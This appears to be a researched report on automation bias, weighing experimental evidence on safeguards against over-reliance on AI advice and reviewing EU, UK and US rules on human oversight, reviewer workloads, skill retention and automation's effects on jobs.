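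Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. For advice shown only after a disagreement, they base this on the cases where people saw the advice. People agreed with correct advice less often in those cases, but that is to be expected because they had all just given a different answer. Across all decisions, the pattern was reversed, with fewer errors when the AI was right and more when it was wrong. Of the 28 errors that matched the AI's, 19 came from people who had made the same mistake as the AI and so were not prompted to think again. The fall in total errors could be due to chance.

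The people who did see a contradiction could often tell good advice from bad. They switched to the AI's answer in 59% of the cases where it was right and 16% of those where it was wrong. In Schemmer's hotel-review experiment, the two rates were almost equal.

### Forcing functions with doctors

The results for doctors are less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. They told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, then lowered its accuracy in stages, from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0% in the last ten. Half the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's.

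Answering first did not improve accuracy overall. On the last ten recordings, doctors who answered first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's verdict first. The initial answers did not become less accurate as the AI got worse, but the doctors became less confident in them. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led doctors to doubt themselves rather than the AI. Only 12.5% of the participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly about changes.

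The study was small, and real systems rarely collapse this quickly. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes another failure, an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing functions did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

Forcing functions may work better on hurried online workers than on professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weaker automation bias, or none, in experiments where experts did a task like their normal work. Five of the nine studies that did find the bias used workers from Amazon's online labour marketplace, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. Making them pause may prompt effort that a doctor would have made anyway.

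Answering first could still be useful practice. Nguyen argues in *Don't let AI steal your first thought*, an opinion article for the BMJ's website, that trainee doctors who always start from an AI's list of diagnoses may never learn to draw up their own. The experiments on programmers and schoolchildren make this plausible, but Nguyen does not test it. The drawback is the time it takes to work out every case, including the many that the AI would have got right.

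### Explanations

Explanations are supposed to show users why an AI gave an answer, so that they can reject badly reasoned ones, but they can also make the AI look competent. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations on three tasks where the AI was about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations didn't improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

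In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, then showed them an AI's verdict and let them change their answer. About half also saw how much features of the car had influenced the verdict. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI was right only half the time. After seeing its verdicts, people changed an average of 1.0 right answers to wrong ones and 0.6 wrong answers to right ones, so the advice lowered their scores.

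People who saw explanations found the AI somewhat more transparent. In the researchers' statistical model, finding it transparent was linked to wrong switches in three ways:

| Link between perceived transparency and wrong switches | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through greater trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible for the outcome | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

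A negative number means fewer wrong switches. Understanding the AI's reasons therefore seemed to help people resist bad advice, but the effects of trusting the AI and holding it responsible outweighed this benefit.

These figures are weaker evidence against explanations than they appear. The researchers randomised who saw explanations, but they could not randomise how transparent people found the AI. People inclined to trust an AI may both call it clear and follow its mistakes. The correlation between receiving explanations and making wrong switches was only 0.105, which could be due to chance in a group of this size. The experiment therefore shows that these explanations did not noticeably reduce over-reliance and gives a plausible reason why, but it does not establish that they increased it.

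Explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the effort of doing the task. Their experiments used mazes. Finding the way through a large maze takes minutes, but anyone can see within seconds whether a line drawn through it crosses a wall. Across five studies with 731 people, according to *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone.

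By the earlier rule, a check that costs $4 and saves $2.50 on average isn't worth making, but it becomes worthwhile if an explanation cuts its cost to $1. Telling the user that a car's mileage counted heavily in its valuation doesn't make the valuation easier to check, because the user still has to know what such a car sells for.

For chatbots, this suggests that a link to the exact sentence in a source document may help more than a paragraph of fluent reasoning. *Who Does What?* cites work by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led users to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers. However, *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which breaking a data analysis into editable steps and assumptions helped users check it. Romeo and Conti report that complex explanations are hard to process, while very simple ones can be especially misleading when the AI is wrong.

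### Showing when the AI is unsure

A confidence score shows users which answers most need checking. Some tools reduce it to three levels, like a traffic light. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right. Each check costs $4, and checking catches half of the errors, avoiding a loss of $100 for each one caught. Checking every answer would then cost $4,000 and avoid $5,000 in losses.

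| Signal | Answers | Wrong answers | Average saving from one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 700 | 14 (2%) | $1 |
| Amber | 200 | 40 (20%) | $10 |
| Red | 100 | 46 (46%) | $23 |

When an AI tool marks its answers green, amber or red according to how confident it is, the user should check only the amber and red ones. Checking those 300 answers catches 43 errors, while checking all 1,000 would catch 50. The drawback is that the 14 wrong answers marked green go unchecked, and an AI that is often wrong when it is confident would mark many more wrong answers green.

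In experiments, showing people how certain the AI is has helped them little. Buçinca and colleagues told some workers how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure, and those workers did no better than workers who saw only the explanation. Raees and Papangelis list showing uncertainty among the interventions that had no effect on appropriate reliance, though they cite only one study. In the face-matching research, a percentage showing how similar the two faces were did not help either. People who asked for the percentage were often already sceptical, and they went on to reject correct advice.

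A confidence score may fail to help because the user can't tell from a number what is wrong with the answer. Someone who learns that an AI is 60% sure of a diagnosis still has to make the diagnosis. In the X-ray experiment described earlier, radiologists became less accurate when they saw predictions the AI was unsure about. A second opinion, which Raees and Papangelis list among the interventions that helped, may be more useful because it gives the user a specific disagreement to look into. Confidence scores have worked well as the basis for selective automation.

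A model that declines to answer when it is uncertain gives the user no wrong answer to accept. If the AI in the table declined to answer the 100 red questions, it would withhold 46 wrong answers and 54 right ones, leaving the user to work on all 100 alone. The tradeoff is worthwhile if errors have serious consequences and the user is competent. Users might also check the remaining answers less, because they assume that a model that declines some questions must be right about the ones it answers.

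### Making users accountable

People who expect to justify a decision have a reason to examine it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), using a simulated flight task like their earlier one. Participants showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This fits the researchers' 1999 finding that people made more errors when they felt the computer had relieved them of responsibility.

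More recent evidence is less favourable. Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks empirical support as a remedy. They cite a 2023 experiment by Kupfer and colleagues in which 93 people selected job candidates with the help of an AI. Measures to make the participants feel responsible had no significant effect. Romeo and Conti's review covers only studies published since 2015, so it leaves out the 2000 experiment. The two experiments' results may also differ because they involved different kinds of accountability. Reminding people that they are responsible is a weaker incentive than telling them that someone will examine their accuracy.

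Matschak and colleagues propose a message such as "Final decision authority remains with you", but did not test one. In their experiment, people who held the AI responsible for the outcome made more wrong switches. Holding the AI responsible may have led them to stop checking its advice, or they may have preferred to blame the AI after following it.

Accountability can also increase deference if people have to answer more for overriding the AI than for following it. A clerk who must justify every override in writing, but not every acceptance, has a reason to accept the AI's answer. Virginia's judges could cite a low risk score to defend a lenient sentence. To reduce over-reliance without encouraging needless overrides, an employer would have to hold people equally accountable for accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice. That requires knowing afterwards which decisions were right.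 Even then, accountability cannot help people who lack the time or knowledge to check the advice. This may also be why paying people for accuracy has had mixed results.

### Warnings and training

The International AI Safety Report suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. Expectations affect behaviour. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier face-matching experiment in which people followed an AI more when they read that it was highly accurate, although its real accuracy was the same. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, people who knew the AI might make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly.

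But a general warning lowers trust in all the advice, because it doesn't identify which answers are wrong. Advice is also hard to disregard once people have seen it. In another face-matching study that Kokje and colleagues cite, participants' decisions reflected the AI's judgements even when they had been told to ignore them.

Seeing a system fail may affect people more than reading that it can. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid's rare failures during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely. The experiment was too small to show much about how often people would follow a wrong diagnosis. Seeing errors can also make people too reluctant to use an algorithm, known as algorithm aversion, as it did in Dietvorst's experiments.

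*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, recommends training clinicians in simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, but reports no test of this. Such training would probably work best if it taught clinicians to recognise the system's typical errors, such as missing a certain kind of fracture. They could then check the advice in those cases and accept it in the rest. The training would need updating whenever a new version of the system made different mistakes.

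A short course in general knowledge of AI could move some people from aversion to overconfidence, since people who knew a little about AI tended to over-rely on it in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment. The doctors in Qazi's study still followed wrong advice after 20 hours of training. Training also doesn't give people more time to check the advice or a personal stake in the outcome.

### Planted errors

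Airports use software called threat image projection to keep screeners alert for rare threats. It inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, then notifies the screener that the threat was not real. An AI tool could similarly give a reviewer a deliberately wrong answer from time to time. If the reviewer accepted it, the tool would correct it before it took effect.

Experiments have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search for tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In follow-up experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and feedback on each answer helped people find more of the rare ones afterwards.

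The 2007 experiments also indicate a drawback of planting targets. When targets were rare, people could distinguish them from other objects as well as when targets were common, but were more inclined to answer that nothing was there. Planting more targets makes people more inclined to say that something is there, which also produces more false alarms. Reviewers of AI output might respond in the same way. Suppose planted errors raise the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer corrects from 30% to 45%, and the share of right answers the reviewer wrongly changes from 2% to 4%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the reviewer corrects 15 more errors per 1,000 answers but wrongly changes 18 more right answers.

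Planted errors may be more useful for measuring how well people check, because an employer can count how many of them a reviewer missed, which is rarely possible with real errors. A precise measurement requires a large sample. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. If the reviewer catches 120 of 200, the interval narrows to between 53% and 67%.

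The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Kokje and colleagues included attention checks that paired a man's face with a woman's while the AI called them a match. In one experiment, they excluded only two of 80 people for failing these checks. Such checks identify people who are not looking at all, but reveal little about who would notice a subtle mistake. An employer that planted only easy errors, such as the wrong digits in the emissions experiment, would greatly overestimate how well its reviewers catch real ones.

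The table compares the safeguards. Some of the effects on under-reliance are inferences, because many of the experiments did not report it separately.

| Safeguard | Effect on over-reliance | Effect on under-reliance | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first, waiting or asking for advice | Lower in some experiments, no improvement in others | Probably higher | Moderate but mixed, and weaker for professionals |
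| Advice only after a disagreement | More final answers matched the AI's errors | Lower | One experiment with few AI errors |
| Explanations in general | Often unchanged, sometimes higher | Lower if people accept more advice | Fairly strong that they do not reliably help |
| Explanations that make checking easy | Lower | Unclear | Moderate, from simple tasks |
| Confidence scores and three-level signals | Little or no change | Little or no change | Weak, from few direct tests |
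| Models that decline to answer | Lower in principle | No advice to reject, but some right answers lost | Reasoning only |
| Accountability for accuracy | Lower in a flight simulation, but responsibility measures had no effect in hiring | Unclear | Weak and conflicting |
| Warnings and experience of errors | More checking, but unclear how many more errors people catch | Probably higher | Weak, from small experiments |
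| General training in AI | Substantial over-reliance remains | Unclear | Weak, as few studies compare trained and untrained people |
| Planted errors | Probably lower | Probably higher | Indirect, from image searches without AI advice |

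## Safeguards in law and in the workplace

Even a well-designed tool cannot help a reviewer who has thirty seconds per case, no power to overrule the AI, or no recent practice at the work. Employers control these conditions, which lawmakers have begun to regulate.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, mentions automation bias by name. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or forms part of a medical device. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the companies that develop these systems, called providers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, reverse its output and stop it. Providers must also help overseers stay alert to their "possible tendency of automatically relying or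 over-relying on the output".

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out separate duties for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. Someone harmed by such a decision can demand an explanation of the AI's role, according to *Deployer obligations*, a guide from the Austrian regulator RTR.

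These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to the amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged hiring tool from 2027 without the duties ever applying to it.

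The AI Act places the duty to make people aware of automation bias only on the provider of an AI system. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the reviewer's workload, training and working environment. They argue that deployers should also have to raise awareness, as part of their duty to provide competent overseers. They also fear that providers will just add a warning to the manual. A warning alone is unlikely to achieve much, since even the trained doctors in Qazi's study followed wrong advice.

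Enforcement would also be difficult. A single wrong decision rarely proves automation bias, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the system's records for signs such as approvals made too quickly for anyone to have read the file.

In some cases, nobody can say what the right decision was. Suppose a provider promises that its hiring tool will select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. This is below the promised 80%, which suggests unfairness, but picking one more woman would make the rates equal, and EU discrimination law does not use a fixed percentage. A reviewer who accepts the list may have deferred to the AI or judged the list fair.

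Laux and Ruschemeier also warn of over-correction. The Act mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion, so a provider worried about fines has a reason to make users suspicious of its system. The deployer and the people it makes decisions about would then suffer the consequences when users reject correct answers.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. Even when a contract or consent permits the decision, the person can contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

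An organisation might try to avoid the ban by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, limited one version of this. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that predicts how likely people are to repay. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it gave her only an outline, citing trade secrets, and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

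The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had it ruled otherwise, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court relied on a German court's finding that a low score almost always led to refusal, according to the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023).

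Under the judgment, how people use a score matters more than whether a person formally signs the decision. It does not specify how often a lender must depart from the score. The rate of agreement would be a poor test, because careful staff would also agree almost every time with a score that was almost always right. A fixed quota of disagreements would encourage lenders to overrule a few scores just to meet it.

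Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed making automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels. The digital rights group EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a March 2026 draft from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop that change. The Council agreed its position on the wider package in October, but White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the EU institutions had yet to negotiate with each other. The existing rule therefore still applies.

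Britain has relaxed its rules on automated decisions. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations to fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people. They must tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", but the Act does not specify how much involvement is meaningful.

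California's privacy regulator defines human involvement more precisely. Its rules, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover technology that replaces human decision-making in areas including hiring, pay and dismissal. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision, so a manager who only clicks "approve" would not qualify. In 2025 California's legislature went further and passed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, calling it too broad. An Illinois law that has applied since January 2026 requires employers to disclose their use of AI in decisions such as hiring and firing and bars them from using AI that discriminates, but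 it does not require a human reviewer.

### Whether oversight rules make tools safer

The legal scholar Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules can do harm. Green examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to catch an algorithm's errors, which research suggested people cannot do reliably. The rules then make a faulty tool look acceptable, because an agency can buy a tool too risky to use alone, add a reviewer who rarely catches its mistakes, and tell the public that a human makes the final decision. The economist Johannes Walter similarly complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that many people treat human oversight as a "panacea".

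Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review the case, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. Under such a rule, the officials behind Robodebt would have had to defend income averaging in public before sending debt letters.

One objection to Green's test is that it applies only to the new tool. If an agency cannot prove that its reviewers will catch an algorithm's errors, unaided officials continue to make the decisions, although nobody has had to prove that they are accurate. A fairer test would compare the whole new process with the old one, as the Swedish breast-screening trial did when it compared radiologists using AI with the usual two readers. Agencies would still need evidence, but they could adopt a tool whose reviewers are mediocre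 at catching errors if the overall results were better than before.

Another reply is that some people do oversee algorithms well. Recruiters at Jobindex chose a more balanced group of candidates than the AI suggested, and the judge in Dane County made better decisions than the algorithm would have alone. But these cases also support Green's proposal, because nobody could have known the results without measuring them. Laux and Ruschemeier reach a similar position from existing law. They argue that because Article 14 requires "effective" oversight, providers should have to reduce automation bias and check that their measures work.

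A reviewer may also be useful to an organisation as someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

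A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how responsibility can fall unevenly. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking at a phone. US investigators named the driver's distraction as the main cause, but they also criticised Uber for inadequate safeguards against automation complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver had clearly neglected the job of monitoring the car, but research since the 1950s had shown that people do this kind of work badly.

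Elish's argument suggests that legal risk may preserve some jobs. Gao and Huang interviewed managers who saw a firm boundary between ordinary business losses and possible lawsuits, not just a difference in degree. A company with that attitude may keep a reviewer who never changes anything, paying them to carry the legal risk even though they may have neither the time nor the authority to reduce it.

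### What human control would require of a reviewer

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would include human oversight. Britain would have to change its own law if the principle meant that a person must review every decision, because since February the law has allowed most decisions to go ahead without human review.

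If governments did apply the principle to individual reviewers, an inspector would need evidence that the reviewers could actually exercise control:

| What the reviewer needs | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|
| Power to reverse or stop the AI | Whether overrides take effect, and whether staff suffer for making them |
| Enough time | Number of cases per hour and time spent on each |
| Evidence that does not come from the AI | Whether reviewers open the original documents |
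| Ability to do the work alone | Results on test cases without AI |
| Judgement about when to overrule | Share of errors corrected and share of right answers spoilt |

Someone who must approve 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each and would probably fail the second test. But a reviewer could pass the first four tests and still make the decisions worse, as the careful reviewer did in the earlier example of an AI that was right 98% of the time. With a system that accurate, people might keep more useful control by deciding which tasks it may do, auditing samples of its work, hearing appeals and being able to switch it off.

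### Keeping reviewers in practice

Aviation has the longest experience of trying to preserve skills that automation has made rare. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to include manual flying in training and ordinary flights, after errors in manual handling had increased. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient, and had limited means of finding out how often they flew by hand. The guidance is weak evidence that encouraging practice preserves skill, because nobody knew how much practice it had produced.

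Binding rules are easier to check. US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly. Nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Those who fall short need 40 hours under supervision before they can resume. All operators also take a practical test every year. Gan and Gan suggest that employers adapt these rules for people who check AI by requiring a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests without AI, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum.

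A mathematical model shows why employers may not voluntarily pay for staff to practise finding errors. In the model, an organisation uses both people and an automated checker to look for errors, and pays for practice only when the benefit exceeds the cost. The table shows simulated results when the checker fails after working without interruption for a long time.

| Automated checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
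|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, people add so little in normal times that the organisation stops giving them routine practice. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because over the long run, including outages, that organisation misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the worst checker. But a low average is not enough if a single error missed during an outage could cause a disaster. Requiring the organisation with the best checker to be able to catch at least half of errors during any outage would raise its costs by about 15%.

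How much skill people need in reserve depends on how quickly it fades and how long new training takes to work:

*skill needed at the start = skill needed throughout ÷ (share of skill kept each period)^(periods until training works − 1).*

If people lose 10% of their skill each period and training takes four periods to work, then when the checker fails they need about 1.37 times the required skill (1 ÷ 0.9³). In the model's main illustration, people who must always catch at least half of errors, while wrongly flagging 5% of correct work, would need to catch about 60% at the start. The 10% loss is only an example, and an employer would have to estimate its own figure by retesting people over time.

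The tests need to be large. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 faulty cases and 100 correct ones would be enough to distinguish reviewers who catch half of errors from those who catch 90%, but not to detect the skill people lose in a single period. The tests need correct cases too because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

Scheduled work without AI is the most obvious way to provide practice, but the Polish colonoscopy centres already used AI on some days and not others, and the doctors' unaided detection rate still fell. Working without AI can also harm patients if the doctor misses something the AI would have found. A hospital could avoid that risk by having doctors practise on old scans with known results. Gan and Gan accept that simulation can replace real work, but caution that the exercises may not include the full range of cases that people meet at work.

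### Workloads, second opinions and junior posts

In American laboratories, each person examining cervical smears by eye may review no more than 100 slides a day. The limit resulted from a law Congress passed in 1988, after reports that overworked staff were missing cancers. The rules require the full 100 to be spread over at least eight hours, an average of at least 4.8 minutes a slide. Laboratories must also re-examine at least 10% of the cases that each screener has called negative, which catches some omission errors.

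A similar limit for people who review AI decisions would prevent the most obvious rubber-stamping. But extra time helps only if lack of time was the problem. It does nothing for a reviewer who cannot recognise the AI's errors, and it may give an overconfident reviewer more opportunity to change right answers to wrong ones. A limit also makes each review more expensive, which gives the employer more reason to remove the reviewer.

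A second reviewer is more likely to catch an AI's errors if they judge independently of the first. If two reviewers each catch half of the errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 75%, but the pair catches only 50% if the second sees the first's approval and simply agrees. In Skitka's simulator, two-person crews made about as many errors as people working alone. Article 14 partly addresses this problem. When an AI system identifies someone from biometric data such as their face, at least two people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police and border authorities, where a false match could be most serious.

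Ideally, the second person would not see the AI's answer either, since the NHS mammogram readers found far more of the cancers missed by the AI when they worked without it. Doing this for every case would double the work. An employer could instead have people judge a random sample of cases without AI and compare the results, which would also keep those people in practice.

Protected junior posts are meant to ensure that someone will still be able to check the AI in ten years. An employer might reserve some routine cases for trainees, who would work them out before seeing the AI's answer. Because rivals can hire the trainees afterwards, a levy on all large employers could spread the cost of training them. Britain has had an apprenticeship levy since 2017, but many firms have spent the money on courses for experienced staff. A levy for junior posts would therefore need tighter rules about who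 benefits.

### Policies aimed at jobs

Consulting workers before automating their jobs can give managers information they lack. At Commonwealth Bank, the union knew that calls were rising when the bank said they were falling. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. It does not require employers to change their plans in response, but earlier EU law gives many workers a right to be consulted about major changes to their work. The *Recital 92* page from the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the passage that preserves those rights. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes a provision that lets member states pass stronger protections or encourage collective agreements.

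The strongest objection to consultation is that it protects people who already have jobs. In the ADP payroll records, the gap among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring. People a firm never hires have no representative in these consultations, and existing staff might even agree to a hiring freeze to protect their own jobs.

Retraining can help people who have lost their jobs, but only if the courses work and there are jobs to train for. A large randomised evaluation of US government employment programmes, published in 2017, found that offering people funding for training on top of other help did not raise their earnings over the following 30 months. Programmes that train people for particular occupations in demand have done better in several trials, but they often select applicants who are likely to succeed, so the results may not apply to everyone AI displaces. Rapid improvements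 in AI also make it harder to predict which occupations will still need people when a two-year course ends.

A tax on automation would make employers pay for some of the harm that layoffs cause to others. It would have the most effect where automation saves the least. A $5 tax would stop the insurer in the earlier example from replacing $100 of human work with an AI that costs $98, but not with one that costs $10. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, the tax would have to be much larger, $30 per task in the example given earlier, to make firms take account of the sales that their rivals lose.

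The most serious objection is that a tax office cannot easily tell when AI has replaced a person. An insurer could keep one clerk, give that clerk software that does the work of ten clerks, and describe the software as assistance. A tax broad enough to cover that case would also fall on useful tools, such as the AI in the Swedish breast-screening trial.

Governments could avoid having to define automation by changing existing taxes. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% but equipment and software at only about 5%, after a series of tax cuts. On those figures, a firm can save money by replacing a worker with a machine that is no more productive. Lower taxes on wages would reduce that incentive, but the government would have to replace the lost revenue.
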